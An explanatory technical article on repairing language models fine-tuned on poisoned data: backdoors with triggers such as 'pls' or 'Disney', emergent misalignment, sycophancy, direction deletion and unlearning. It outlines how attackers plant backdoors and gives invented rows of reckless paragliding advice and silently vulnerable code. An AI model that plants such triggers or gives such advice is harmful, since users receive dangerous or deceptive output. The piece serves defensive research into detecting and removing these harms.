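# Removing the harm from poisoned training examples while keeping the skills they taught

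## What a harmful training example also teaches

Language models learn many of their abilities and habits from examples, and a single example can teach both useful and harmful things. A developer who discovers this after training can discard the model or try to remove the harm and keep the rest. Post-hoc methods attempt this removal on a model that has already been trained on the bad examples.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, built a dataset in which the two lessons are easy to tell apart. They had the language model GPT-4.1 translate the answers in an existing collection of reckless advice about extreme sports into French. In an invented but typical row, a user who has made two tandem paragliding flights asks whether to take a course before flying alone, and the answer, in French, is that courses are for timid people and the user should go on the next windy afternoon.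 A model trained on 5,000 such rows starts answering in French and also starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to sport.

French is the benign skill here, meaning the legitimate ability that the rows teach, and the harmful effect is the recklessness and everything that develops from it. A poisoned example is any training example that teaches a harmful effect, whether an attacker planted it or it got in by accident. GPT-4.1 also wrote a second set of answers in French that were harmless. Each of these is a clean twin, a corrected version of a poisoned example that keeps the prompt and the skill but removes the harm. The model in this experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could already write French, so the rows teach it the habit of answering in French. The experiment uses French as a stand-in for skills that are harder to score.

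### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, each a prompt with an answer to imitate. Each step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) more probable given the prompt. This objective doesn't separate the different things an answer can teach. In the paragliding answer, the French and the bad advice consist of the same tokens, so an update that makes those tokens more likely can strengthen both.

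Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Riché and colleagues used a cheaper technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For an input x the layer then computes

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and B and A have an inner dimension (the rank) of 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Hu and colleagues report a 35-megabyte adapter for GPT-3, a 350-gigabyte model. Because the adapter is added to the original weights, anyone who still has it can subtract BA to recover the original model.

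### Backdoors, sycophancy and misalignment that spreads

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which the attacker picks a trigger t and a function g(x, t) that inserts the trigger into an ordinary input x, then pairs each altered input with a response the attacker has chosen. The attacker adds these pairs to the clean training data. Ordinary training on the combined set produces a model that responds normally to clean inputs and gives the attacker's response to triggered ones.

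The trigger can be very small. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, one trigger is the token "pls" at both ends of the prompt, and another is a Gen-Z style of phrasing. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "Disney" as the trigger in a sentiment-labeling task. After poisoning, the model tends to give texts that mention Disney whatever label the attacker chose.

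Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user writes that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6 and asks for confirmation, and the answer warmly and correctly confirms it. If the user is right in every row of the dataset, the model learns agreement along with arithmetic, and may go on to confirm wrong answers. The idea of a clean twin fits this case poorly, because no single row contains an error to correct. The harm comes from what the dataset leaves out, so a clean version needs some prompts in which the user is wrong.

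The standard training data for deception is insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known dataset, which pairs 6,000 requests for Python programs with vulnerable code. In an example of this kind, again invented, a user asks for a function that looks up a customer by name. The answer puts the name straight into a database query, without warning that a visitor who types the right string could read the whole table. The example teaches a model to write working Python, but also to give users vulnerable code without telling them.

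Training on that dataset led to the discovery of emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on the insecure code also gave toxic responses to general prompts. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the data framed as educational. The educational result suggests that vulnerable code alone does not cause the broader misalignment. Presenting the code without mentioning its vulnerabilities also seems to matter. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the same effect outside programming, after training on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

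*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment more strictly, as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes. Both the prompts and the misaligned content must fall outside the training domain, and the increase must be a real change in behaviour rather than a loss of competence. By this definition, a model that learned bad medical advice and gives more of it does not show emergent misalignment. The French dataset therefore teaches two harms, reckless advice about sport and misbehaviour on everything else, and a repair could remove one but leave the other.

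### Deletion and separation

Let C be the clean training data, P the poisoned examples and P′ their clean counterparts. Training on C and P together produced the damaged model. People trying to repair it often aim for one of two targets without saying which.

Deletion aims for the model that training on C alone would have produced. Machine unlearning, a field that grew up around privacy law and people's right to have their data removed, has the same goal. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that the updated model should ideally behave as if the poisoned samples had never been in the training set. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, adopt this target for data that someone has manipulated or mislabelled. They measure a repaired model's accuracy on the inputs that the manipulation affects and on all other inputs, and their gold standard for both is a model retrained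 without any of the manipulated data. *ToxScreen* likewise pairs each backdoored model with one trained on the same data minus the poisoned samples.

Separation aims to produce the clean-twin model, which is the model that would result from training on C and P′. That model has learned everything legitimate that the poisoned examples could teach.

With the French dataset, the two targets are very different. Every row is poisoned, so C is empty, and perfect deletion gives back the model as it was before fine-tuning, with no habit of answering in French. Perfect separation gives a model that answers in French and gives sound advice about paragliding. The two targets are nearly the same when C already has plenty of examples that teach the skill. If an attacker slips "pls" into one in a hundred rows of ordinary conversation, the clean rows teach conversation well enough that almost nothing is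 lost by deleting the poisoned ones. That may be why backdoor researchers have mostly settled for deletion. Deletion is the wrong target when the poisoned rows contain much of what the model was supposed to learn. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) compared correcting and deleting the same rows of bad medical advice before fine-tuning. The models trained on the corrected rows answered unseen medical questions better than the models trained with those rows deleted.

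The clean-twin model is used for measurement, not as a remedy, because a developer who had clean twins for all the poisoned examples could simply train on them. Riché and colleagues call their version "oracle-like" for this reason. Researchers who write their own poisoned data can usually write the twins too. For instance, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) has an aligned and a misaligned answer to every prompt across twelve combinations of domain and task, with 4,500 prompts in each.

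Comparing a harmful dataset with its harmless twin is more reliable when the two match closely. For twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, using the same configuration and random seed. The controls showed almost no rise in misalignment, which is good evidence that the harm comes from the answers and not from the prompts or from fine-tuning as such. The thirteenth dataset, insecure code, shares fewer than 5% of its prompts with its secure counterpart, so comparing the two mixes the effect of bad code with the effect of different requests. Even when the prompts are identical, the answers can differ in length or polish. For example, a harmless French answer that GPT-4.1 wrote from scratch may be better French than a translation of a reckless one, and part of any measured gap in skill would then come from the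 quality of the writing.

### What to measure

The main measure for backdoors is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. In the Disney case, it is the share of test prompts mentioning Disney that receive the attacker's label. A low rate is not enough, because a model that produces gibberish on every triggered input also scores zero. The first of Goel and colleagues' two scores therefore measures whether the model gives the right answer on the affected inputs. Clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger, shows whether the model kept its ordinary performance.

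Measuring the misalignment rate requires a judge, usually another language model. In the convention Epifano follows, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers with coherence above 50 count as coherent, and coherent answers with alignment below 30 count as misaligned. The rate is the share of coherent answers that are misaligned. Epifano asked each model 56 open-ended questions, 20 times each. Riché and colleagues used 48 questions and a different cut-off, a harmfulness score above 70, so rates from the two papers are not directly comparable.

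This rate has weaknesses that bear on any claim of repair. Incoherent answers drop out of it, so a method that garbles the model leaves a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers to judge. Domingues and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning alone could do this: in one of their eight models the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points on average. A single rate also hides which behaviours have changed. They measured eight separately, among them deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and expressed each change as a fraction of the room it had left to rise:

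change = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Fine-tuning on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 on this scale, averaged over the eight models, while the misalignment rate on the eight most commonly used questions was 0.00. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A repair could therefore reduce the misalignment rate on those questions to zero and still leave much of the deception, for example.

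Collateral loss is anything of value that a model loses when the harm is removed. The model can get worse at the benign skill the example taught, less capable in general, or less safe.

Detecting the loss of a skill requires a test of that skill. Epifano kept 200 medical prompts out of training and had a judge grade the model's answers to them against good reference answers. This caught damage that multiple-choice medical benchmarks missed. To measure general capability, Domingues and colleagues use tests of science questions, school mathematics and following explicit instructions, none of which need a judge. If capability falls by more than five percentage points while misalignment rises, they flag the result as possibly confounded, because a model can look worse behaved when it is only less competent.

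A procedure meant to make a model safer can also make it less safe, which is easy to overlook. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model refuse requests whenever the trigger was present. Most defences left the attack success rate near 100%. One reduced it to 0.5% but also made the model significantly more harmful. Inside the model, the planted refusals look much like the refusals developers want, so a method that targets the planted ones is liable to damage the others too.

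### Skill retained and harm removed

Raw scores mean little without reference points. A French score of 65 is a good result if the clean-twin model scores 66 and a poor one if it scores 95. Two fractions supply the reference points:

skill retained = (skill after removal − skill before training) / (skill of clean-twin model − skill before training)

harm removed = (harm of poisoned model − harm after removal) / (harm of poisoned model − harm of clean-twin model)

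"Before training" means before the fine-tuning on poisoned data. Harm can be the misalignment rate, the attack success rate or a sycophancy score. The scale ends at the clean-twin model's score rather than at zero, because even a healthy model scores above zero on some of these measures. For example, it declines some requests with or without a trigger. Riché and colleagues instead anchor their measure of suppression to the model before fine-tuning, which gives nearly the same result as long as training on the twins doesn't change the level of harm.

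The numbers in the following table are invented.

| Model | Skill score | Misalignment rate | Skill retained | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 2% | – | – |
| Poisoned | 80 | 42% | 100% | 0% |
| Clean-twin | 80 | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned, after a removal method | 65 | 6% | 75% | 90% |
| Poisoned, adapter subtracted | 20 | 2% | 0% | 100% |

The removal method keeps 45 of the 60 points that the clean twins would have taught (75%) and removes 36 of the 40 percentage points of added misalignment (90%).

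The bottom row shows why the harm figure is not enough on its own. Subtracting the adapter removes every trace of the poisoned training, so it gets the best possible harm score, but it also removes the French, which was the reason for training. Riché and colleagues make the same point about methods that act during training. They note that setting the learning rate to zero "trivially prevents" emergent misalignment, because the model then learns nothing. They rank variants of a method by the fraction of skill retained minus the fraction of harm remaining. On the invented numbers, the removal method scores 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65, while subtracting the adapter and leaving the poisoned model alone both score 0. The formula weighs skill and harm equally, which few people would accept for a backdoor in a bank's software, so it is safer to report both fractions than only their difference.

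Riché and colleagues also warn about a less obvious way that experiments can make a method look better than it is. Some experiments aim to keep a narrow behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, while preventing it from spreading more broadly. Any technique that stops training from generalising at all will then look excellent. In the French dataset, the French and the misalignment both spread beyond sport, so a technique that blocks all generalisation loses the French too.

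These fractions have limits. When the clean twins teach little, the denominator is small, so measurement noise has a large effect: with a skill score of 76 before training and 80 for the clean-twin model, an error of one point shifts the result by 25 percentage points. The share of skill retained can also be negative. If the French score in the table fell to 14, the share would be −10%, meaning that the repair had left the model worse at French than it was before it saw any of this data. Riché and colleagues clip negative values to zero so that one odd result cannot dominate an average, which is reasonable for averaging but hides this kind of damage. Both fractions also cover only the skill and the harm that someone chose to test. A repair that also lowered the model's arithmetic score by ten points, or made it stop refusing dangerous requests, would still score 75% and 90%.

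## When two lessons in the same data can be told apart

Suppose two developers have the same 5,000 rows of reckless sports advice in French. The first wanted a model that answers in French, and the recklessness got in by accident. The second studies reckless models and wanted the recklessness, but used French text only because it was available. Both run the same training and get the same model. A repair method that uses only the rows and the model will give both developers the same result, so at least one of them loses what they meant to keep.

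Any method that works for the first developer therefore relies on further information, even if nobody lists it as an input. This is the identification problem. The method has to locate the two lessons separately, and someone has to choose which one to remove. If some rows were reckless in English and others sensible in French, comparing rows would locate both lessons, and the developer would only have to name the unwanted one. When every row is both French and reckless, comparing rows does not separate the two lessons.

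Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved a related result for classifiers. Their example has a label and two yes-or-no features. Feature 1 matches the label in 75% of rows and feature 2 in 85%. Two different processes could have produced these rows:

- Feature 1 determines the label with a steady reliability of 75%. Feature 2 is a by-product that matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
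- Feature 2 determines the label with a steady reliability of 85%. Feature 1 is a by-product that matches 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

Pooling the halves gives every combination of values the same frequency under both processes. For instance, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of rows. A model that should rely on the steady feature therefore can't identify it from the pooled data. Lin and colleagues' theorem extends this to any pooled data in which a misleading feature correlates with the label.

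Another test used coloured handwritten digits. In one version of the dataset the digit's shape was the steady feature, and in the other its colour was. A method that guesses the missing split from the data scored 67.2% on new images when shape was the steady feature and 17.8% when colour was. A method that received the true split scored 66.4% and 84.7%. The guessing method had a built-in preference for shape, which helped only when shape was the steady feature.

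Language models also have built-in preferences, and these often help. Pretraining has already exposed the model to French without recklessness and recklessness without French, so the model may represent them separately even if the two always appear together in the poisoned rows. This can make it possible to locate each lesson, but not to choose which to keep, because nothing in pretraining indicates that this developer wants the French.

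### An earlier case: birds and backgrounds

Researchers had already found that image classifiers can learn useful features even when they rely on misleading ones. In Waterbirds, their standard test, a network must classify birds as landbirds or waterbirds. The background, land or water, matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, so a network can do well by looking at the background. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) built a version in which the background always matched. A network trained on it got 38.4% right on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, against 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. It had learned to recognise the birds well, but its final layer gave too much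 weight to the background.

They replaced only the final layer, training a new one on a small set of pictures in which all four combinations were equally common. On standard Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The average fell because backgrounds do help with typical pictures.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found a limit to the method, using images with a handwritten digit above a photo of a car or truck, where the digit was the misleading feature. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, they could not recover the photo's features well from the trained network, though they could recover the lower half's features when it was something easier, such as a second digit. In the theoretical analysis in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the useful feature well only if that feature predicts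 the label with much less noise than the misleading one. Otherwise the learned features can be worse than those the network had before training.

Later researchers retrained on held-out data with the same imbalance as the training data, instead of a balanced set, and this still seemed to help. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement when the held-out set really had the same balance of groups as the training set. The successful variants had been balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to pictures that the first network got wrong. The gain came mainly from this extra information, which is consistent with the identification argument.

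Retraining the last layer is now mostly of historical interest for this problem. It suits a bird classifier, which has one output, because the final layer determines which feature controls that output. A language model's French and recklessness appear together in the same long answer, so researchers look for the two lessons in the model's internal activations instead.

### Five kinds of further information

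| Source | What it supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A known trigger | Pairs of inputs, with and without the cue, that switch the harm on and off | Harms that need no trigger |
| Clean twins | Pairs of answers that share the skill and differ in the harm | Accidental differences, such as length or polish |
| Examples of the harm alone | The harm without the skill, such as reckless advice in English | Whether the model represents the harm the same way in both settings |
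| A trusted reference model | A record of everything that training changed | Which of the changes are the skill |
| A concept direction | A place inside the model at which to intervene | Whether the direction also carries part of the skill |

A trigger and a set of twins are valuable for the same reason. Both give the developer pairs, and subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever they have in common. A developer will rarely have twins for every row, but a sample can be enough to estimate an average difference. The reference model is the easiest to obtain, since it is usually the model before fine-tuning. On its own, it only lets the developer undo everything the fine-tuning taught, including the French. Combined with examples of the harm alone, it can help the developer identify which part of the change to undo.

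### What deleting a direction costs

At each layer, a language model represents its input as activations, which are long lists of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, each list has 3,584 entries, so it is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Many methods assume that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in this space and gets stronger as the activations extend further along that direction.

Let s be the skill direction and h the harm direction, both of length 1. Their cosine c measures their overlap: 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are identical. To delete h, a method subtracts from each activation x whatever part of it lies along h. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula, which in this notation is

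x′ = x − (h · x)h

Applying it to an activation that consists of the skill alone gives s − ch. The part of this that still lies along s is

s · (s − ch) = 1 − c²

Suppose the harm direction h = (1, 0) and the skill direction s = (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine c is 0.6. Deleting h sets the first coordinate of s to zero and leaves (0, 0.8), whose component along s is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the model loses 36% of its skill signal. It keeps 99% when c = 0.1, only 19% when c = 0.9, and nothing when c = 1. Small overlaps therefore remove very little of the skill. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so losing skill this way is mainly a concern when the skill and the harm are related.

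A developer who cares more about the skill can instead delete only the part of h that is perpendicular to s. This keeps all of the skill signal, but it also keeps a fraction c² of the harm, or 36% in the example. Whenever c is above zero, deleting a single direction cannot both remove all of the harm and keep all of the skill.

The 0.64 measures signal strength, not test performance. Later layers might work well with a weaker signal, or the skill might fail once the signal falls below some threshold. For any c below 1, though, some of the skill's signal remains, and further training could amplify it.

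The calculation also assumes that h is known, but a developer has to estimate it. Suppose the true directions for French and recklessness are perpendicular, so that deleting recklessness should leave French intact. The developer averages the difference between the activations for reckless French answers and those for ordinary English ones. That difference contains both lessons. If they are equally strong, the estimate lies halfway between h and s and has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Deleting it removes half of the French signal and leaves half of the recklessness. With clean twins, both sides of the comparison are in French, so the French cancels and the estimate is close to h. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that other factors that occur together in the data can contaminate an estimated direction.

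Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* how badly removing a concept can damage a model. They began with text classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so a correct removal should have changed nothing. The removal method trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept in the activations, deleted the direction the probe used, and repeated this many times. In one task, the text classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of words like "no" and "never". Whenever the concept correlated with the correct answer, accuracy eventually fell to chance. On a synthetic task, stopping the removal early left a classifier that relied on the concept more than the original had.

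Kumar and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a probe will use the skill's features even when the concept's own features are enough to detect it perfectly. They suggest using pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, as an example and its clean twin do, but add that these pairs work only to the extent that they cover the concept's different forms.

### Where the linear picture fails

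The 1 − c² rule depends on the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some features that way. A lot of evidence supports the weak form, but the strong form has counterexamples, such as a small recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false for today's language models. If a harm has a curved or layered representation, deleting one direction removes only part of it.

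Even linear features can interfere with one another, because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three concepts in a plane, which cannot all be perpendicular to one another. Some overlap between a skill and a harm may therefore be unavoidable.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that changing one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular and so have zero overlap. This happens because later layers process activations in non-linear ways. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured the effect for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models. The cosine between two behaviours' directions predicted only modestly how much steering one changed the other. The cosine can therefore give an early warning with little compute, but the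 developer still has to test the skill after the repair.

### Harms that occupy little space

Despite these problems, several harmful effects have turned out to depend on only a few directions. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few components from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. They built the dictionary, which had 2.1 million entries called latents, from pretraining data rather than the harmful rows, so it added information that those rows lacked.

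The researchers ran GPT-4o on a set of test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each latent by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations as the model wrote, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten latents stood out because adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

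The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The rise in its activity separated misaligned models from aligned ones without error across the datasets tested. Its activity had already risen when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches the model many characters, and that training on bad advice amplifies the ones likely to give it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, likewise report a persona direction that causes emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models.

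These experiments are much stronger evidence about the harm than about the skill, because a model could get worse at Python and still write fluently enough to stay within the limit of 10% incoherent answers. The ten latents also have different effects. Steering towards the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire could produce those errors. A developer who suppressed only the toxic persona might therefore not remove the factual errors.

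The second piece of evidence concerns subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. In one example from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the sequences. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often.

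They computed two vectors, each an average over many prompts:

teacher vector = activations with the cat instruction − activations with a neutral instruction

student vector = activations of the student − activations of the original model

As training went on, the student's shift became increasingly aligned with the teacher vector. In a control student, trained on numbers written under the neutral instruction, the cosine stayed at about 0.1. Adding the student vector to the original model produced much of the preference without any training. When the researchers replaced the student's activation along only this direction with the original model's, they removed more than half of the trait. When they instead deleted the teacher vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait.

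The control also gives a rough idea of separability because it was trained on number sequences without the trait, so it serves as a clean-twin model. If its shift represents the skill, a cosine of 0.1 means that deleting the teacher vector would remove about 1% of the skill signal. This is an inference from the geometry, since the study's preference questions test only the trait. The single-vector account also has exceptions. Part of the preference survives the replacement in Qwen2.5-7B, and the effect appears reliably with LoRA adapters but not when training adjusts all the weights.

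A compact harm gives the developer a small target, but the skill may lie in the same place. A model trained on maths problems in which the user is always right might use a single "agree with the user" direction for both correct and incorrect confirmations. The harm would then be as compact as possible, but c would be close to 1. Planted refusals raise the same difficulty because they look much like legitimate ones inside the model.

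Compact harms also don't always share a direction across datasets, so deleting a direction taken from a different poisoned model can make misalignment worse. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted misalignment directions from models fine-tuned on different harmful data. Bad medical and bad financial advice gave similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.77 in the model Olmo-3.1-32B, while medical advice and insecure code gave a cosine of −0.04. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Deleting its own direction cut the rate to 1.30%, but deleting the one from insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

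Fine-tuning on harmful data can also do damage by weakening something the model already had. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the latents whose activity had fallen during fine-tuning on bad advice. The one that fell most is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies and on explanatory writing. Steering towards it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent. Deleting a toxic direction would not by itself restore a latent like this. The researchers found it by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, so a developer needs a copy of the original model to use the same method.

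## Deleting or unlearning the poisoned examples

The most direct repair works on whole examples. The developer finds the poisoned ones, then either retrains the model without them or uses approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained model to approximate the result of retraining. Retraining is reliable if the developer has found every poisoned example, but it can take as much compute as the original training. Approximate unlearning aims to take far less.

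A list of bad examples identifies the harmful rows but not the part of each row that does the harm, so deleting or unlearning those rows in the French dataset would remove the French too.

### How unlearning algorithms change a model

A model's loss on an example measures how improbable the model finds the answer it is supposed to learn. Ordinary training lowers the loss. Gradient ascent raises it on the poisoned examples P:

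θ ← θ + η∇L_P(θ)

θ stands for the weights, η is the step size, and the gradient ∇L_P is the direction in which the loss on P rises fastest. The rule has no natural end point, so the developer has to decide when to stop. Each step on the invented paragliding row makes the French words less probable along with the bad advice.

Continued training takes ordinary steps on the clean examples C alone:

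θ ← θ − η∇L_C(θ)

Further training on clean data is meant to make the model gradually forget whatever it is no longer trained on. This does little damage to the skill, but no step targets the poisoned examples, so the training actively counteracts the harm only if the clean data happens to contradict it.

Selective synaptic dampening involves no further training. It estimates how much each weight matters from the squared gradients of the loss, once on the poisoned examples (I_P) and once on the training data as a whole (I_D). Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, state the rule. If I_P for weight i is more than α times I_D, the weight shrinks:

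θᵢ ← βθᵢ, where β = min(λ × I_D / I_P, 1)

With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that matters 50 times more for the poison than for the rest of the data shrinks to 2% of its value, while one that matters five times more does not change. The method assumes that the harm depends on a few weights that the skill hardly uses.

### Eight algorithms with a complete list

Pawelczyk and colleagues gave eight algorithms every poisoned example, which is more than a real developer could expect to have. Three were the methods above. A fourth was continued training with random noise added to each step. Two changed only the last three layers, either by training them further on clean data or by retraining them from scratch. NegGrad+ combined gradient descent on clean data with a little gradient ascent on the poisoned examples. SCRUB trained a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on clean examples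 and differ from them on poisoned ones. Each algorithm could use up to 10% of the compute of the original training.

The researchers tested an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, and the language model GPT-2 on film reviews. Poison made up roughly 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data. They used four attacks:

- An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy on everything.
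- A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen picture, by means of small changes to other pictures.
- A backdoor attack plants the Disney trigger in GPT-2.
- A Gaussian attack adds random noise to some inputs. It barely affects behaviour, but the noise leaves a statistical trace in the model, which researchers can use to check whether the examples still influence it.

Continued training did well against the indiscriminate attack. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary test images, by number of poisoned training images.

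| Model | 750 poisoned | 1,000 poisoned | 1,250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Continued training | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Continued training, last three layers | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Last three layers retrained | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A model retrained without the poison scored 89.24%. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance level for ten classes. Continued training probably worked because this attack damages what the model learns from clean pictures, so training on more of them repairs the damage.

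The other attacks were harder to undo. For the Gaussian attack, the researchers measured how often a test recognised a poisoned example when it wrongly flagged 1% of the comparison cases. Perfect unlearning would reduce this rate to 1%. It was 2.8% both before unlearning and after continued training. The noisy version reduced it to 1.5%, with accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 89.9% for retraining. Gradient ascent reduced it to 1.8%, but accuracy fell to 62.1%. Ascent also weakened the targeted attack on ResNet-18, but accuracy again fell by well over ten points. No method removed the Disney backdoor from GPT-2.

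The evidence on the targeted attack is thinner than the rest because, even before unlearning, the attack failed on about 70% of the pictures the researchers tried. GPT-2 is also a small, old model. Still, an algorithm that fails when given a complete list of the poisoned examples is unlikely to succeed with a partial list.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poisoned examples move the model further than clean ones do, so a small compute budget runs out before the algorithm can undo the change. Using a simple classifier on ResNet-18's features, they compared the effects of removing 384 poisoned images and 384 random clean ones, and found that the poisoned images had shifted the weights much more.

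The other explanation is that training on clean data moves the model in the wrong direction to undo the poison. The test of this used a linear regression on synthetic data, with 1,000 poisoned and 3,200 clean examples chosen to shift the model by the same amount. Training steps on the clean data were nearly perpendicular to the change needed to undo the poison. If the same holds in a deep network, extra training on clean data will not remove the poison, and an algorithm has to use the poisoned examples. Both explanations were tested only on linear models, so they remain hypotheses for larger models.

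Using the poisoned examples for unlearning has its own difficulty, because most of them have correct labels. Only the Disney attack flipped the labels. The others changed only the input, so a poisoned photo of a truck is still labeled "truck" and still teaches the model what trucks look like. A model retrained without that photo loses almost none of this knowledge, since thousands of clean truck photos remain. Gradient ascent instead trains the model not to call the photo a truck. That may be part of why accuracy fell to 62.1%, although Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test this.

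Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, make the argument precise for randomly chosen examples. Suppose a developer deletes n random examples and retrains. The chance that the new model's accuracy on the deleted examples differs from its accuracy on fresh test data by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2nε²)

For 1,000 examples and a difference of five percentage points, that is about 1.3%. A model that gets 90% of new pictures right should therefore get about 90% of the deleted ones right, and an algorithm that lowers this figure moves away from its target. Poisoned examples are not a random sample, but if one is a correctly labelled photo of a truck, a model that never saw it should still usually recognise the truck.

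In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, most runs of gradient ascent either barely changed the model or broke it. Some runs seemed to unlearn ten random images, but only with a learning rate and stopping point that a developer could not have known to choose in advance. The paper also shows that, in logistic regression, correlations between the deleted and retained data can cause a mixture of ascent and descent to leave the model further from the retrained model than it was at the start.

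### When part of the poison stays in the data

Developers rarely find all the poisoned examples, and if some remain, even full retraining can fail. Goel and colleagues added a small white patch to 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the total, and relabelled them all as one class. Deleting 400 of them and retraining from scratch did not remove the backdoor, because the model learned it again from the other 100.

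Dampening removed the backdoor when the researchers had identified only 50 of the poisoned images. It edits the weights directly and doesn't train on the remaining data, so the undiscovered poison can't restore the backdoor. But it lowered accuracy on other images by 8.94 percentage points in CIFAR-10 and 3.25 points in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

The method failed completely on Goel and colleagues' second manipulation, which swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. Their explanation is that the patch depended on a few exceptional weights, some of which mattered about 800 times more for the poison than for the other data. For the swapped labels, no ratio exceeded 200, and many more weights seemed to be involved. Dampening also failed on Pawelczyk and colleagues' Gaussian attack, even with every poisoned example identified. A harm can therefore be spread over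 too many weights, or be too subtle, for this method to remove. The language-model harms that depend on a few directions in the activations may not be easier to remove, since many weights can contribute to one direction.
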